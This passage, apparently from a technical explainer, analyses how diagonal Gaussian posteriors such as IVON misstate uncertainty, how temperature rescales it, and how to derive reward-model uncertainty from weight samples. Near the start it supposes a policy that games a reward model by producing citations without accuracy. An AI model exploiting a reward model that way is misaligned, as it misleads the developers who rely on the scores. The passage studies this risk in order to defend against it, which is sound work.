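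Suppose a model predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2 and has 100 training examples, all with the input (1, 1). The noise has variance 1, and each weight has an independent prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The data determine the sum w1 + w2 closely but give no information about how it divides between the weights. If the sum is 3, the pairs (1, 2), (2, 1) and (−4, 7) fit equally well.

The exact posterior is a Gaussian with the precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance matrix)

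[[101, 100], [100, 101]].

Each example adds 1 to all four entries of the precision matrix, and the prior adds 1 to each diagonal entry. Inverting the matrix gives each weight a variance of 0.50 and the two weights a correlation of −0.99. If one weight is higher than expected, the other is lower by almost the same amount.

The best diagonal Gaussian gives each weight a variance of 1/101, or about 0.0099, which is about fifty times smaller than the weight's true variance. This is the one-weight formula 1/(λ(h + δ)) with λ = 100, h = 1 and δ = 0.01, so IVON would arrive at the same value with perfect curvature estimates. In a diagonal Gaussian, w2 can't compensate for a change in w1, so any change in w1 alone makes the sum wrong.

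The variance of the prediction depends on the input:

| Input | Exact variance | Diagonal variance | Diagonal ÷ exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.010 | 0.020 | 2.0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.0099 | 0.020 |
| (1, −1) | 2.0 | 0.020 | 0.0099 |

The diagonal Gaussian gives the same variance to the training input and to (1, −1), where there are no data. This variance is twice the correct value on the training input and a hundredth of the correct value on (1, −1), so no single rescaling of the variances can correct both errors.

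A reward model could have this problem with any two features that always occur together in its comparisons. For example, the better responses might always be both accurate and full of citations. The data would then show how much the two features are worth together but not separately. A policy trained against the reward model could learn to produce citations without accuracy, which corresponds to the input (1, 0). The exact posterior gives the score for this input a standard deviation of 0.71, while the diagonal Gaussian gives it 0.10. A pessimistic reward based on the diagonal Gaussian would barely lower the score.

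### The general result for linear models

Odgers, Riegler and colleagues proved in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) that the same errors arise throughout Bayesian linear regression if the noise level is known and every weight has the same prior variance. In this setting, the best diagonal Gaussian has exactly the right mean, so all its errors are in the variances.

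The exact posterior varies independently along a set of perpendicular directions, its principal directions. In the example these are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with variances v of 1/201 and 1. Odgers and colleagues show that the fitted variance d of a weight satisfies

1/d = Σ c_k / v_k,

where c_k is the squared cosine of the angle between the weight's own axis and direction k. These coefficients add up to 1, so d is a weighted harmonic mean of the exact variances. In the example, 1/d = ½ × 201 + ½ × 1 = 101. The weight's true variance is the ordinary weighted average of the same numbers, or 0.50. Small values dominate a harmonic mean, so a single well-determined direction can shrink the variance of every weight that contributes to it. The diagonal Gaussian is exact only if the principal directions line up with the weights' axes.

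Overestimates and underestimates also balance, in that the ratio of fitted to exact variance, averaged over the principal directions, is always 1. In the example the ratios are 201/101 and 1/101. Odgers and colleagues write that they have no intuitive explanation for this balance, though the proof is short. In a large model, it can force a very large overestimate in one direction. If a model has 1,000 principal directions and the ratio is close to zero in 999 of them, it must be close to 1,000 in the last.

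The overestimates occur where the training data lie. The fitted variance is never too small along the direction in which the training inputs vary most, and its average over all the training inputs is never too small either. The second result follows from a formula that holds for both posteriors:

average variance at the training inputs = (noise variance / N) × (P − s × sum of the weights' variances).

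Here N is the number of examples, P the number of weights and s the prior precision. In the example, the weights' exact variances add up to 1.005, which gives (2 − 1.005)/100, or 0.010. The diagonal variances add up to 0.020, which gives (2 − 0.020)/100, or about 0.020. The diagonal Gaussian makes the weights' variances too small, so the amount subtracted is too small and the predictive variance on familiar inputs is too large.

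Mean-field methods overestimate the uncertainty of predictions, on average, when test inputs resemble the training data, although researchers have usually described these methods as underestimating uncertainty. The usual description is correct for the weights, and for predictions on average if test inputs are equally likely to point in any direction.

The overestimate can grow with the number of weights. Suppose each input is spread equally over 1,000 weights but has the same length as (1, 1). The exact variance on a training input is still 0.010, but the diagonal Gaussian gives 1.67, close to the prior's 2. Odgers and colleagues prove that the fitted variance returns to the prior's as the number of weights grows. Their proof keeps the exact variance in the data direction fixed, so the result requires that inputs do not get longer as weights are added.

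### Regression experiments and the step to deep networks

Odgers and colleagues tested these results on curved functions, using regression on a fixed set of bump-shaped features. This model is still linear in its weights, so they could compute the exact posterior. With 16 features, the diagonal Gaussian's predictions closely matched the exact ones. With 1,024 features, the exact predictions hardly changed, but the diagonal Gaussian's error bars became far too wide around the data.

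They then used several real regression datasets with 500 features. In each, they held out some test points at random and others from one end of a chosen feature's range, so that these would be unfamiliar. On the training data and the random test points, the diagonal Gaussian came closest to the exact predictions when they narrowed it. Matching the exact predictions on the unfamiliar points always required a wider distribution than on the random ones, and often a wider one than the original fit. The pattern held for five measures of the distance between predictions.

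Deep networks differ from these linear models in that their exact posterior isn't Gaussian, the best diagonal Gaussian may not have the right mean, and training changes the features as well as the weights that combine them. The linear theory is most useful close to a trained solution, where the output changes roughly in proportion to small changes in the weights. There, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights takes the place of the input x. A deep network's loss also tends to be sharply curved in a few directions and almost flat in the rest, which are the conditions that produce the largest errors in the linear model.

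The direct evidence for deep networks is preliminary. Odgers and colleagues used IVON to train two networks on points from a sine curve, one with layers of 16 units and one with layers of 512. Both fitted the data reasonably well, but the larger network had much wider error bars around the training points. This agrees with the theory, although neither network was compared with its exact posterior. The initial curvature h0 could also contribute to the wider error bars.

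### Pruned units, gaps in the data and wide networks

Shen and colleagues cite three earlier lines of theoretical work that made researchers doubt whether variational learning could work for neural networks at all.

The oldest of these papers is *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (Trippe and Turner, 2017). Overpruning means that training switches off more hidden units than the data justify. The variational objective encourages this because every weight whose distribution differs from its prior adds to the KL term. Suppose a unit has 50 incoming weights, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 under a prior of 1. Together they add about 90 nats, even if their means are zero. If they return to the prior, they add nothing, but the unit's output becomes pure noise. Training can suppress that noise by holding the unit's outgoing weight near zero with a standard deviation of 0.01,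 which adds about 4 nats. The unit therefore stays on only if it improves the fit by more than the difference, about 86 nats.

A silenced unit adds almost nothing to the prediction or to its spread, even on inputs where it might have mattered. GPT-2 models trained with IVON had slightly better perplexity than those trained with AdamW, so pruning can't have removed much useful capacity from them. But it could still have reduced their uncertainty on unfamiliar text.

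The second doubt concerns inputs that fall between groups of training points. In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) trained networks with one hidden layer of 50 units on noisy values of a sine wave, with the training inputs in two separate clusters. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the reference method, gave narrow error bars at the clusters and wider ones in the gap between them. The diagonal Gaussian's error bars had about the same width in both places. A Laplace approximation that included all correlations between weights and used a linear approximation of the network gave error bars that widened in the gap.

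For a simple kind of network, they proved that a diagonal posterior cannot widen there. The network has one layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its incoming weights are fixed and its outgoing weights are independent. The variance of the output is then

Σ Var(outgoing weight) × (unit's output)² + Var(bias).

Each squared output is a convex function of the input, meaning that between any two points on its curve, the curve never rises above the straight line joining them. The sum is convex too, so the variance in a gap cannot exceed the larger of the variances at its two ends. For example, suppose the two units compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and both outgoing weights and the bias have variance 0.01. The output's variance is 0.02 at x = −1 and x = 1, but only 0.01 at x = 0, in the middle of the gap.

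Foong and colleagues confirmed that the missing correlations were responsible. They kept a network's learned incoming weights fixed and gave its outgoing weights their exact posterior, including correlations. The uncertainty in the gap then rose.

They also showed that the problem may not appear on ordinary test sets. On standard regression datasets with randomly chosen test points, the diagonal Gaussian was among the best methods. They then sorted each dataset by one input variable, trained on the outer two thirds and tested on the middle third. On two of the datasets, the diagonal Gaussian did about as badly as a network with a single weight setting, which scored dozens or hundreds of nats worse than the Laplace approximation. Laplace was the only method that did well on the random test points and avoided such failures on the middle third, but when it includes all correlations between weights,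 the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of weights.

*Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker et al., 2022) raises the third doubt. As Odgers and colleagues summarise it, the predictions of certain mean-field networks return to the prior as the networks get wider, even on familiar inputs. This failure is stronger than the one in linear regression, where only the variance returns to the prior and the mean stays correct. IVON's results on ImageNet and GPT-2 show that large networks trained in practice can still learn from their data.

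### Whether depth solves the problem

A diagonal Gaussian over the weights of a deep network can produce correlations that a single layer cannot. Suppose a network computes b(a1·x1 + a2·x2) with three independent weights. Let a1 and a2 have means of 1 and −1 with very little variance, and let b have mean 0 and variance 0.5. The variance of the output is then almost exactly

0.5 (x1 − x2)².

This gives about 0 at (1, 1), 0.5 at (1, 0) and 2 at (1, −1), nearly the same values as the exact posterior gives in the two-weight example. The products b·a1 and b·a2 are correlated because changing b changes both.

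*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), a follow-up by Foong, Burt and others, shows that a diagonal Gaussian can approximate any predictive mean and standard deviation if the network has more than one hidden layer and enough units. But with a single hidden layer, under certain conditions, the variance between two points cannot exceed the sum of the variances at those points.

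Training may not find a good solution even when one exists, because the variational objective measures the distance between distributions over weights, and a distribution that gives the right predictive variance may score poorly. The follow-up placed two clusters of data at random positions in five dimensions and measured the uncertainty along the line between them. Single-layer networks were often less uncertain between the clusters than at them. Deeper networks also had too little uncertainty in the gap, or were as uncertain at the data as between the clusters.

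*Liberty or Depth* (2020) uses the same theory to argue, more optimistically, that deep networks don't need complicated posteriors over their weights. In its one-dimensional experiment, deeper networks had more uncertainty in the gap in the data, though less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), which repeats the argument, shows that uncertainty in the gap widens little with one hidden layer of 100 units and clearly with three. The experimenters considered temperatures from 0.1 to 100 to find a suitable balance between the prior and the data. Their result shows that a deep diagonal Gaussian can learn to be more uncertain in a gap, but doesn't establish that it will do so at standard settings.

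Shen and colleagues tested IVON on the same kind of problem, and their plot shows its uncertainty widening between groups of data. This is a counterexample to the claim that mean-field training always fails there. However, one success in one dimension is weak evidence about a language model with thousands of features, and *VIKING* (2025) reported uninformative weight samples from IVON on a similar problem.

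Their experiment with distorted photographs gives broader evidence. They tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on images with noise, blur and other distortions at five levels of severity. IVON performed best when the distortions were mild, but SWAG was clearly better when they were severe. The SWAG posterior in this comparison kept correlations between weights along 20 directions, while IVON's kept none. The linear theory predicts this kind of reversal as inputs become less familiar. SWAG also follows a different training schedule, so the correlations may not be the whole explanation.

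### One peak among many

A Gaussian has a single peak, but the posterior of a neural network has many. Some peaks represent the same function. For instance, swapping all the weights of two hidden units doesn't change the network's predictions, so missing one of these peaks does no harm. Other peaks represent solutions that disagree on new inputs, and a single Gaussian misses that disagreement, as the gain from combining five IVON runs suggested.

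The variational objective favours covering one peak well, because it penalises putting probability where the posterior has little far more than it penalises missing a peak. Suppose a weight's posterior has two equal peaks at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A Gaussian that matches one peak has a KL divergence from the posterior of log 2 (0.69 nats). A Gaussian with the posterior's overall mean and variance covers both peaks, but its divergence is about 18 nats because it puts much of its probability in the empty region between the peaks.

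This problem is separate from the missing correlations. The two-weight posterior has only one peak, yet the diagonal Gaussian still gets its predictions wrong. A richer family of distributions can correct one problem without correcting the other.

### Richer families of distributions

**Mixtures.** A mixture of Gaussians can cover several peaks. If its components have equal shares, the variance of a prediction is

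average variance within a component + variance of the components' means.

One IVON model measures only the first part, and an ensemble of ordinary networks measures only the second. Multi-IVON, a mixture of five IVON runs, includes both but takes five times the training computation and memory of one run. The winning entry in the 2021 NeurIPS competition used Multi-IVON, so the entry's closeness to the reference posterior supports a mixture more than a single diagonal Gaussian. But each component of the mixture is still diagonal. In the two-weight example, all five runs would arrive at the same Gaussian, so the mixture would have the same errors as a single run.

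**Stochastic projections.** *VIKING* addresses the correlations by separating weight changes that affect predictions on the training data from those that don't, and giving each group its own variance. In the two-weight example, the groups are the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), so two variances would be enough to reproduce the exact posterior. Splitting each random draw between the groups takes extra computation, which IVON avoids by drawing each weight separately. Odgers and colleagues suggest that such methods may succeed because they avoid excess variance on familiar data.

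**Low-rank factors.** *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) writes each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices, ABᵀ, and puts a diagonal Gaussian on the entries of A and B. Weights in the same row or column share some of these entries, so they become correlated, much like the two products that share b in the earlier example. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, rank 16 needs distributions for 131,072 entries instead of 16.8 million.

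The method resembles LoRA but has no fixed matrix underneath, so the whole layer is limited to rank 16 and every weight matrix of higher rank gets zero probability. This does little harm if the best full matrix is already close to low rank, and more if it isn't. Toure and Stephens trained fully connected networks, transformers and LSTMs (networks that process a sequence step by step) from scratch on tables, text, time series and images. They report much better detection of unfamiliar data than with a full-size diagonal Gaussian, and often better calibration. Their models used up to 33 times fewer parameters than an ensemble of five ordinary networks, though the ensembles could still have a better likelihood on familiar data.

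IVON-LoRA gets some of the same correlations without extra computation or memory because it learns distributions for both of its thin matrices, A and B. These correlations don't remove the problem entirely, because close to a trained solution a reward model's score is roughly linear in the entries of A and B, and those entries can share data just as w1 and w2 do.

**Score-based fitting.** *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, 2026) changes the objective instead of the family of distributions. A score here is the gradient of a distribution's log-density with respect to the weights, not the output of a reward model. The method samples weights from the current distribution, then adjusts that distribution so that its scores at the sampled weights match the posterior's. A penalty keeps each new distribution close to the previous one.

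Kim tested this on ViT-L-32, an image transformer with about 305 million weights, which started from pretrained values. The comparison was with ADVI, which optimises the usual variational objective by ordinary gradient steps, as Bayes by Backprop does:

| Dataset | ECE, ADVI | ECE, score-based | Negative log-likelihood, ADVI | Negative log-likelihood, score-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.252 | 0.247 |
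| Flowers | 0.158 | 0.008 | 0.512 | 0.493 |
| Aircraft | 0.062 | 0.052 | 2.075 | 2.053 |
| Textures | 0.190 | 0.090 | 1.219 | 1.194 |

Calibration improved on all four datasets, but likelihood improved only slightly. On Aircraft, MC dropout had a slightly better likelihood than the new method. Each step took 0.43 seconds instead of 0.30, but used 2.3 gigabytes of memory instead of 6.9.

These large experiments used a diagonal Gaussian, so they don't show what correlations would add. In the two-weight example, score-based fitting would give each weight the same variance of 1/101. The samples of w1 and w2 are independent, so the effect of w2 on the gradient for w1 averages out, as it does under the usual objective. Kim combined the method with richer families, but only on a much smaller scale. On an artificial three-dimensional target with two peaks, a mixture fitted with the method came about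 ten times closer than one fitted with ADVI. Kim also used a normalising flow, which turns a simple distribution into a more complicated one through a series of learned transformations. It worked on forecasting networks only after Kim had reduced them to fewer than 5,000 weights.

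## How the temperature sets the size of the reported uncertainty

The size of IVON's variances also depends on the effective sample size λ, which the developer chooses. Each weight has the standard deviation

σ = 1 / √(λ(h + δ)).

If the curvature h and the weight decay δ stay fixed, multiplying λ by 100 divides every standard deviation by 10. In the one-weight example, raising λ from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces the sharp weight's standard deviation from 0.045 to 0.0045 and the flat weight's from 0.71 to 0.071. The flat weight remains about sixteen times as uncertain as the sharp one. Training therefore determines how the weights rank in uncertainty through h, but the overall scale of the uncertainty depends partly on the chosen λ.

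### λ in theory and in practice

Standard Bayesian inference sets λ to N, the number of training examples. A larger λ corresponds to a temperature T = N/λ below 1. Shen and colleagues used λ = N on ImageNet, but later work with language models used much larger values. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* describes λ = 10⁹ as common, although its training set has about 17,000 problems.

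| Experiment | N | λ | T = N/λ | σ compared with λ = N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 1,281,167 | 1 | the same |
| IVON-LoRA on the small WinoGrande set | 640 | 500,000 | 0.0013 | 28 times smaller |
| Reinforcement learning, Olmo 3 | about 17,000 | 10⁹ | 0.000017 | about 240 times smaller |
| Reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math | about 17,000 | 10¹⁰ | 0.0000017 | about 770 times smaller |

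The main reason for these large values is stability. Shen and colleagues found that a λ above N can improve and stabilise short fine-tuning runs on very small datasets. Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON*, suggest using the smallest λ that keeps training stable.

That rule works for training, but the limit of stability depends on factors such as the learning rate and the number of weight samples per step, which have little to do with how much can be learned from the data. In the reinforcement-learning experiments on Olmo 3, for example, raising λ from 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ hurt C3PO but barely affected M3PO, a variant that compares responses only within each weight sample.

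Even N can be hard to define for a reward model. A rater who ranks four responses to one prompt produces six comparisons, but these comparisons are not independent.

The initial curvature h0 also affects the size of the reported uncertainty. When Shen and colleagues raised h0 from 0.1 to 5 for a small network on CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed within half a percentage point, but the ECE fell from 0.039 to 0.007 at h0 = 0.5 and then rose to 0.033. When they used the variances to predict test loss, they chose h0 from three values, partly to make the predictions accurate. The accuracy of these predictions is therefore weaker evidence that IVON finds the right size of variance on its own.

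### Tempering the likelihood or the whole posterior

A developer can apply a temperature in two ways. Tempering the likelihood gives a distribution proportional to

likelihood^(1/T) × prior,

so at T = 0.1 each example counts ten times and the prior stays as it was. Tempering the whole posterior raises the prior to the power 1/T as well, which makes a Gaussian prior narrower.

In IVON, the difference depends on what happens to δ, which equals the prior precision divided by λ. If the developer raises λ and lowers δ in proportion, the prior stays the same and only the likelihood changes. If the developer raises λ and leaves δ alone, the whole posterior changes. For the one-weight example, T = 0.01 has these effects:

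| | T = 1 | Likelihood only, T = 0.01 | Whole posterior, T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp weight, standard deviation | 0.045 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |
| Flat weight, standard deviation | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.071 |
| Flat weight, mean as a share of w* | 50% | 99% | 50% |

Whether we temper the likelihood or the whole posterior hardly matters for the sharp weight. For the flat weight, tempering the likelihood moves the mean almost all the way to the value that best fits the training data, so it changes the prediction as well as the uncertainty. Tempering the whole posterior leaves the mean in place and multiplies every variance by T.

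### The cold posterior effect

If the likelihood and prior were right and the posterior exact, there would be no reason to expect a temperature other than 1 to predict better. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) tested this in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* by drawing weight samples with careful Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of sampling methods that can come close to the exact posterior. At T = 1, the averaged predictions were systematically worse than those of simpler methods, including single networks trained with SGD. Temperatures far below 1 improved the averaged predictions significantly, for example for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

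This improvement is called the cold posterior effect. Wenzel and colleagues tempered the whole posterior, so a weight setting that is twice as probable as another at T = 1 is 1,024 times as probable at T = 0.1. They asked how a more accurate approximation would help if the true posterior predicts poorly.

One explanation for the cold posterior effect is data augmentation, which means training on cropped or mirrored copies of each image. A mirrored photograph carries some new information but is not an independent example, and the standard Bayesian model has no simple way to count it. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) found no cold posterior effect once they turned augmentation off. On film reviews, their averaged predictions at T = 1 were better than those of an ensemble of 50 ordinary networks. They add that a different temperature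 may still help when the test data differ from the training data.

Another possibility is that the likelihood assumes too much noise in the labels. Suppose a dataset's curators keep an image only if three labellers independently agree. If each chooses the recorded label with probability p, all three do so with probability p³, which amounts to tempering the likelihood at T = 1/3. The same could happen in a reward model if developers discard comparisons on which raters disagree. According to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), Aitchison first proposed curation as a cause, but it explains only part of the effect.

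The prior may also be a cause, because researchers usually choose a Gaussian with equal variances for convenience. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (Noci, Roth and colleagues, 2021) shows that each of these three factors alone can produce the effect, so it probably has more than one cause.

Odgers and colleagues add a fourth explanation, error in the approximation. Their linear models have the correct likelihood and prior and use no data augmentation, yet a diagonal Gaussian predicts better on familiar inputs at T below 1, because cooling compensates for the excess variance that the Gaussian assigns to those inputs. This error can't explain the results of Wenzel and colleagues, whose sampling did not assume independent weights, but it could well apply to IVON.

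Odgers and colleagues favour tempering the likelihood when the problem lies in the model or the data augmentation. When the aim is to match the exact posterior's predictions, they prefer tempering the whole posterior, because in their setting this keeps the mean correct.

### Why no single temperature fits every input

In the example with two weights that share their data, the diagonal Gaussian has the right mean, and T multiplies the variance of every prediction by the same factor. The temperature needed to match the exact variance depends on the input:

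| Input | Exact variance | T needed | Variance at T = 0.5 | Variance at T = 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.010 | 0.50 | 0.010 | 2.0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.50 | 51 | 0.005 | 1.0 |
| (1, −1) | 2.0 | 101 | 0.010 | 2.0 |

At T = 0.5, the variance is correct on the training input but 200 times too small at (1, −1). At T = 101, the variance of each weight returns to its prior value of 1, and the variance on the training input is 200 times too large.

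With more weights, the conflict gets worse because familiar inputs need a lower T. If each input is spread equally over 1,000 weights, T must be about 0.006 to match the exact variance on a training input. On an input perpendicular to the training data, the diagonal variance is 1.67 and the exact variance is 2, so matching them requires a T of about 1.2. Lowering T to 0.006 would reduce the diagonal variance on that input from 1.67 to 0.010.

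Odgers and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 2 and 1,024 weights, each averaged over 10,000 repetitions. On familiar test points, the best temperature was below 1 in both cases and much lower with 1,024 weights. On points perpendicular to the training data, the best temperature was above 1 with 2 weights and about 1 with 1,024 weights.

On familiar points in the larger model, setting the temperature T too low also did far less harm than setting it too high. A T near zero omits only a small uncertainty, while T = 1 gave almost as much uncertainty as the prior. In their experiments on real regression data, unfamiliar points always needed a higher temperature than familiar ones, which suggests that the conflict isn't peculiar to artificial examples.

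### Tempering in wide linear networks

Some wide mean-field networks lose the mean of their predictions to the prior as well as the variance. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, asked whether tempering the likelihood can restore both. They analysed networks with one hidden layer and no activation function, and let the temperature fall with the number of hidden units:

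T = k / width^c,

where k and c are positive constants.

The temperature T must fall faster with width to change the variance than to change the mean. Moving the mean away from zero adds an amount proportional to T × √width to the objective, while the possible improvement in fit doesn't grow with the width. The mean can therefore move away from zero only if T falls at least as fast as 1/√width. At the optimum, a single hidden unit produces the whole mean, but all the units contribute to the variance. The variance starts to change only when T falls as fast as 1/width, and by then the prior no longer pulls the mean toward zero, so the mean equals the ordinary least-squares prediction.

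In a simulated dataset of 40 examples, these are the values that the predictions at one test input approach as the network widens, with k chosen to match either the exact mean or the exact variance:

| Method | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1.03 | 0.25 |
| Diagonal Gaussian, T = 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Diagonal Gaussian, T proportional to 1/√width | 1.03 | 0.50 |
| Diagonal Gaussian, T proportional to 1/width | 2.05 | 0.25 |

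Zhang and Randrianarisoa prove that no schedule of this form recovers both the mean and the variance. A temperature that gives accurate predictions can therefore leave the uncertainty wrong. The proof concerns the best possible solution for a linear network. They leave open whether gradient-based training reaches that solution and whether deeper or nonlinear networks behave similarly. They also do not analyse tempering the whole posterior.

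### Changing the temperature after training

A developer can also train with one λ and draw weight samples with another. This rescales the variances without affecting the means or the stability of training. In their 2024 paper, Cong and colleagues did this for Llama 2 7B, multiplying the variances by factors from 0, which leaves only the mean weights, to 1. As the factor rose, the error rate generally rose and the negative log-likelihood fell. The two ends of the range were:

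| Questions | Factor | Accuracy | ECE | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six datasets | 0 | 78.9% | 0.172 | 1.60 |
| Average of six datasets | 1 | 77.8% | 0.106 | 1.11 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0 | 69.9% | 0.258 | 1.97 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1 | 66.3% | 0.107 | 1.00 |

On ARC-Challenge, sampling with the full variance more than halved the calibration error but lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. Some of that drop may come from averaging only ten weight samples.

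Cong and colleagues found a much weaker trade-off in 2025, when they tested Llama-3.2-3B on college-level questions after fine-tuning it on elementary science:

| λ compared with training | Factor on the variances | Accuracy | ECE | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 | 41.8% | 0.120 | 1.27 |
| 2 times | 0.5 | 42.3% | 0.134 | 1.28 |
| 5 times | 0.2 | 42.9% | 0.121 | 1.28 |
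| 10 times | 0.1 | 42.8% | 0.119 | 1.28 |
| Mean weights only | 0 | 42.4% | 0.131 | 1.29 |

Increasing λ fivefold raised accuracy by 1.1 points with almost no change in calibration. Most accuracies for individual subjects have standard errors of 1 to 2 points, so this gain could be partly noise. The λ used in training was already at least 50 times the number of training questions, so even a factor of 1 corresponds to a temperature of 0.02 or less. The experiment didn't include factors above 1, although linear theory suggests that unfamiliar questions may need them.

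### Choosing a temperature on held-out data

For a reward model, the developer can set aside some comparisons, train once on the rest, and then try several temperatures. For each T, the developer multiplies every σ by √T, draws weight samples, averages the predicted probabilities and computes the negative log-likelihood on the held-out comparisons, then keeps the T with the lowest result. Trying ten temperatures with 16 samples each takes 160 runs of the model per response but no further training. The held-out comparisons should come from prompts that are absent from the training set, because otherwise they would be too similar to the training data.

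This procedure can fail because familiar comparisons may contain almost no information about T. If the reward model puts one response 2 points ahead of another, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on that difference, the averaged probability is 0.880. Cooling the posterior by a factor of 100 reduces the standard deviation to 0.01 and raises the probability only to 0.881, a change too small to detect with a held-out set of ordinary size. For an unfamiliar pair with the same 2-point lead but a standard deviation of 3, the same cooling raises the probability from about 0.72 to 0.88. Cooling would therefore remove most of the reported uncertainty about the unfamiliar pair while hardly changing the held-out score.

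When familiar held-out comparisons do favour one temperature, it may be far too low for the responses that a policy discovers while training against the reward model. This can happen because a diagonal Gaussian tends to have too much variance on familiar inputs, and in the simulations of Odgers and colleagues, overcooling did little harm on those inputs.

A developer could reduce this risk by adding a second held-out set of human-labelled responses from policies already optimised against an earlier reward model. If the best temperatures for the two sets differed greatly, one value couldn't serve both. Even so, the second temperature would suit only the kinds of unfamiliar response in that set. In the two-weight example, a temperature fitted at (1, 0) would be 51, about half of what (1, −1) requires.

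## From uncertain weights to uncertain rewards

IVON learns a distribution over weights, but a developer who uses a reward model needs to know how uncertain its scores are. The conversion takes five steps:

1. Train the reward model on the comparisons with IVON instead of AdamW, using the Bradley–Terry loss. Both responses in a comparison must go through the same weight sample.
2. Choose a temperature on held-out comparisons.
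3. Draw K weight samples and keep them.
4. Score every response with each of the K samples.
5. Take the mean of a response's K scores as its reward and their variance as its uncertainty.

A variance estimated from a few samples is rough. If the scores follow a Gaussian, the standard error of an estimate from K samples is √(2/(K − 1)) times the true variance. That is 82% of the true variance with 4 samples, 37% with 16 and 18% with 64.

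As of October 2026, there appears to be no published reward model trained with IVON, so how well IVON's variances would work in one is an open question. *RewardUQ* surveys the uncertainty methods used in reward models, including ensembles, MC dropout, Laplace approximations and networks that predict a variance for each response. It lists no method that uses a variational distribution over a network's weights. The closest evidence comes from the Laplace-LoRA reward models of Yang and colleagues and from IVON-LoRA on two-option tasks such as WinoGrande.

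### Why the variance of a single score can mislead

Step 5 can produce a large uncertainty that has no effect on any choice between responses. Suppose four weight samples score response A at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and response B to the same prompt at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. Each response's scores have a variance of 1.67, but every sample scores A exactly 0.5 higher than B, so all four give the same ranking and the same probability, 0.62, that a rater would choose A.

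The samples differ only by a shared offset, an amount that a weight sample adds to both scores. The offset cancels in the difference between the scores:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B) = 1.67 + 1.67 − 3.33 = 0.

The covariance measures how far the two scores rise and fall together across weight samples. A developer who stores only a mean and a variance for each response has thrown it away. To see what this loses, suppose the four samples had given B the same scores in reverse order:

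| | Same order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Scores of B | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 | 3.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 |
| Mean and variance of A | 2.5 and 1.67 | 2.5 and 1.67 |
| Mean and variance of B | 2.0 and 1.67 | 2.0 and 1.67 |
| A − B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −2.5, −0.5, 1.5, 3.5 |
| Variance of A − B | 0 | 6.67 |
| Samples that prefer A | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The means and variances are identical in both columns, although the samples agree in one and split evenly in the other.

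Methods that give each response its own interval lose the same information. *RewardUQ* sets each interval to the mean score plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation, then compares the top of one interval with the bottom of the other. With a multiple of 2, A's interval runs from −0.08 to 5.08 and B's from −0.58 to 4.58. The probability that a rater prefers A is then bounded by 0.009 and 0.997 in both columns of the table, even though every sample in the first column gives a probability of 0.62.

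Shared offsets arise because the comparisons contain no information about them. For a weight in a linear final layer, the curvature of the Bradley–Terry loss is

h = average of p(1 − p) × (difference between the two responses' features)²,

where the feature is the number that the weight multiplies. If a feature has the same value on both responses in every comparison, h is zero, and the weight keeps its prior variance however many comparisons there are.

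For example, suppose the final layer has only two features, one that always equals 1 and one that measures quality. With 1,000 comparisons, λ = 1000 and δ = 0.001, each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1. If the responses in each comparison differ by 1 in quality and p(1 − p) averages 0.2, the weight on quality has a variance of about 0.005, while the weight on the constant feature keeps a variance of 1. For two responses with qualities of 2 and 1.5, each score then has a standard deviation of 1.01, but the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of only 0.035. The calculation already assumes perfect curvature estimates, so better training would not remove the uncertain offset that the constant feature adds to both scores.

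Offsets can also vary from prompt to prompt. Raters normally compare responses to the same prompt, so a weight sample could add 3 to the score of every response about contract law and subtract 2 from the score of every response about cooking without changing the training loss. Subtracting the weight sample's overall average score would not remove these offsets.

The simplest remedy is to compare scores within each weight sample. For two responses, one subtracts B's score from A's in each sample and takes the variance of the K differences. For a larger set of candidates, one can subtract each sample's average score over all the candidates for that prompt before computing each response's variance. In the first column of the table, this leaves A at 0.25 and B at −0.25 in every sample, so neither score varies. Both calculations require the same K weight samples for every response. If the software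 draws new samples for each response, the scores become independent, and the variance of A − B is about 3.3 in both columns instead of 0 in the first and 6.67 in the second.

Another remedy, used in training the *RewardUQ* ensembles, is to penalize the squared sum of the two scores in each comparison. This penalty does not constrain the difference between the scores. *RewardUQ* notes that many developers overlook this step. Subtraction removes the offset exactly, but the penalty controls it on new prompts only to the extent that its effect generalizes.

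### Which weights should be uncertain

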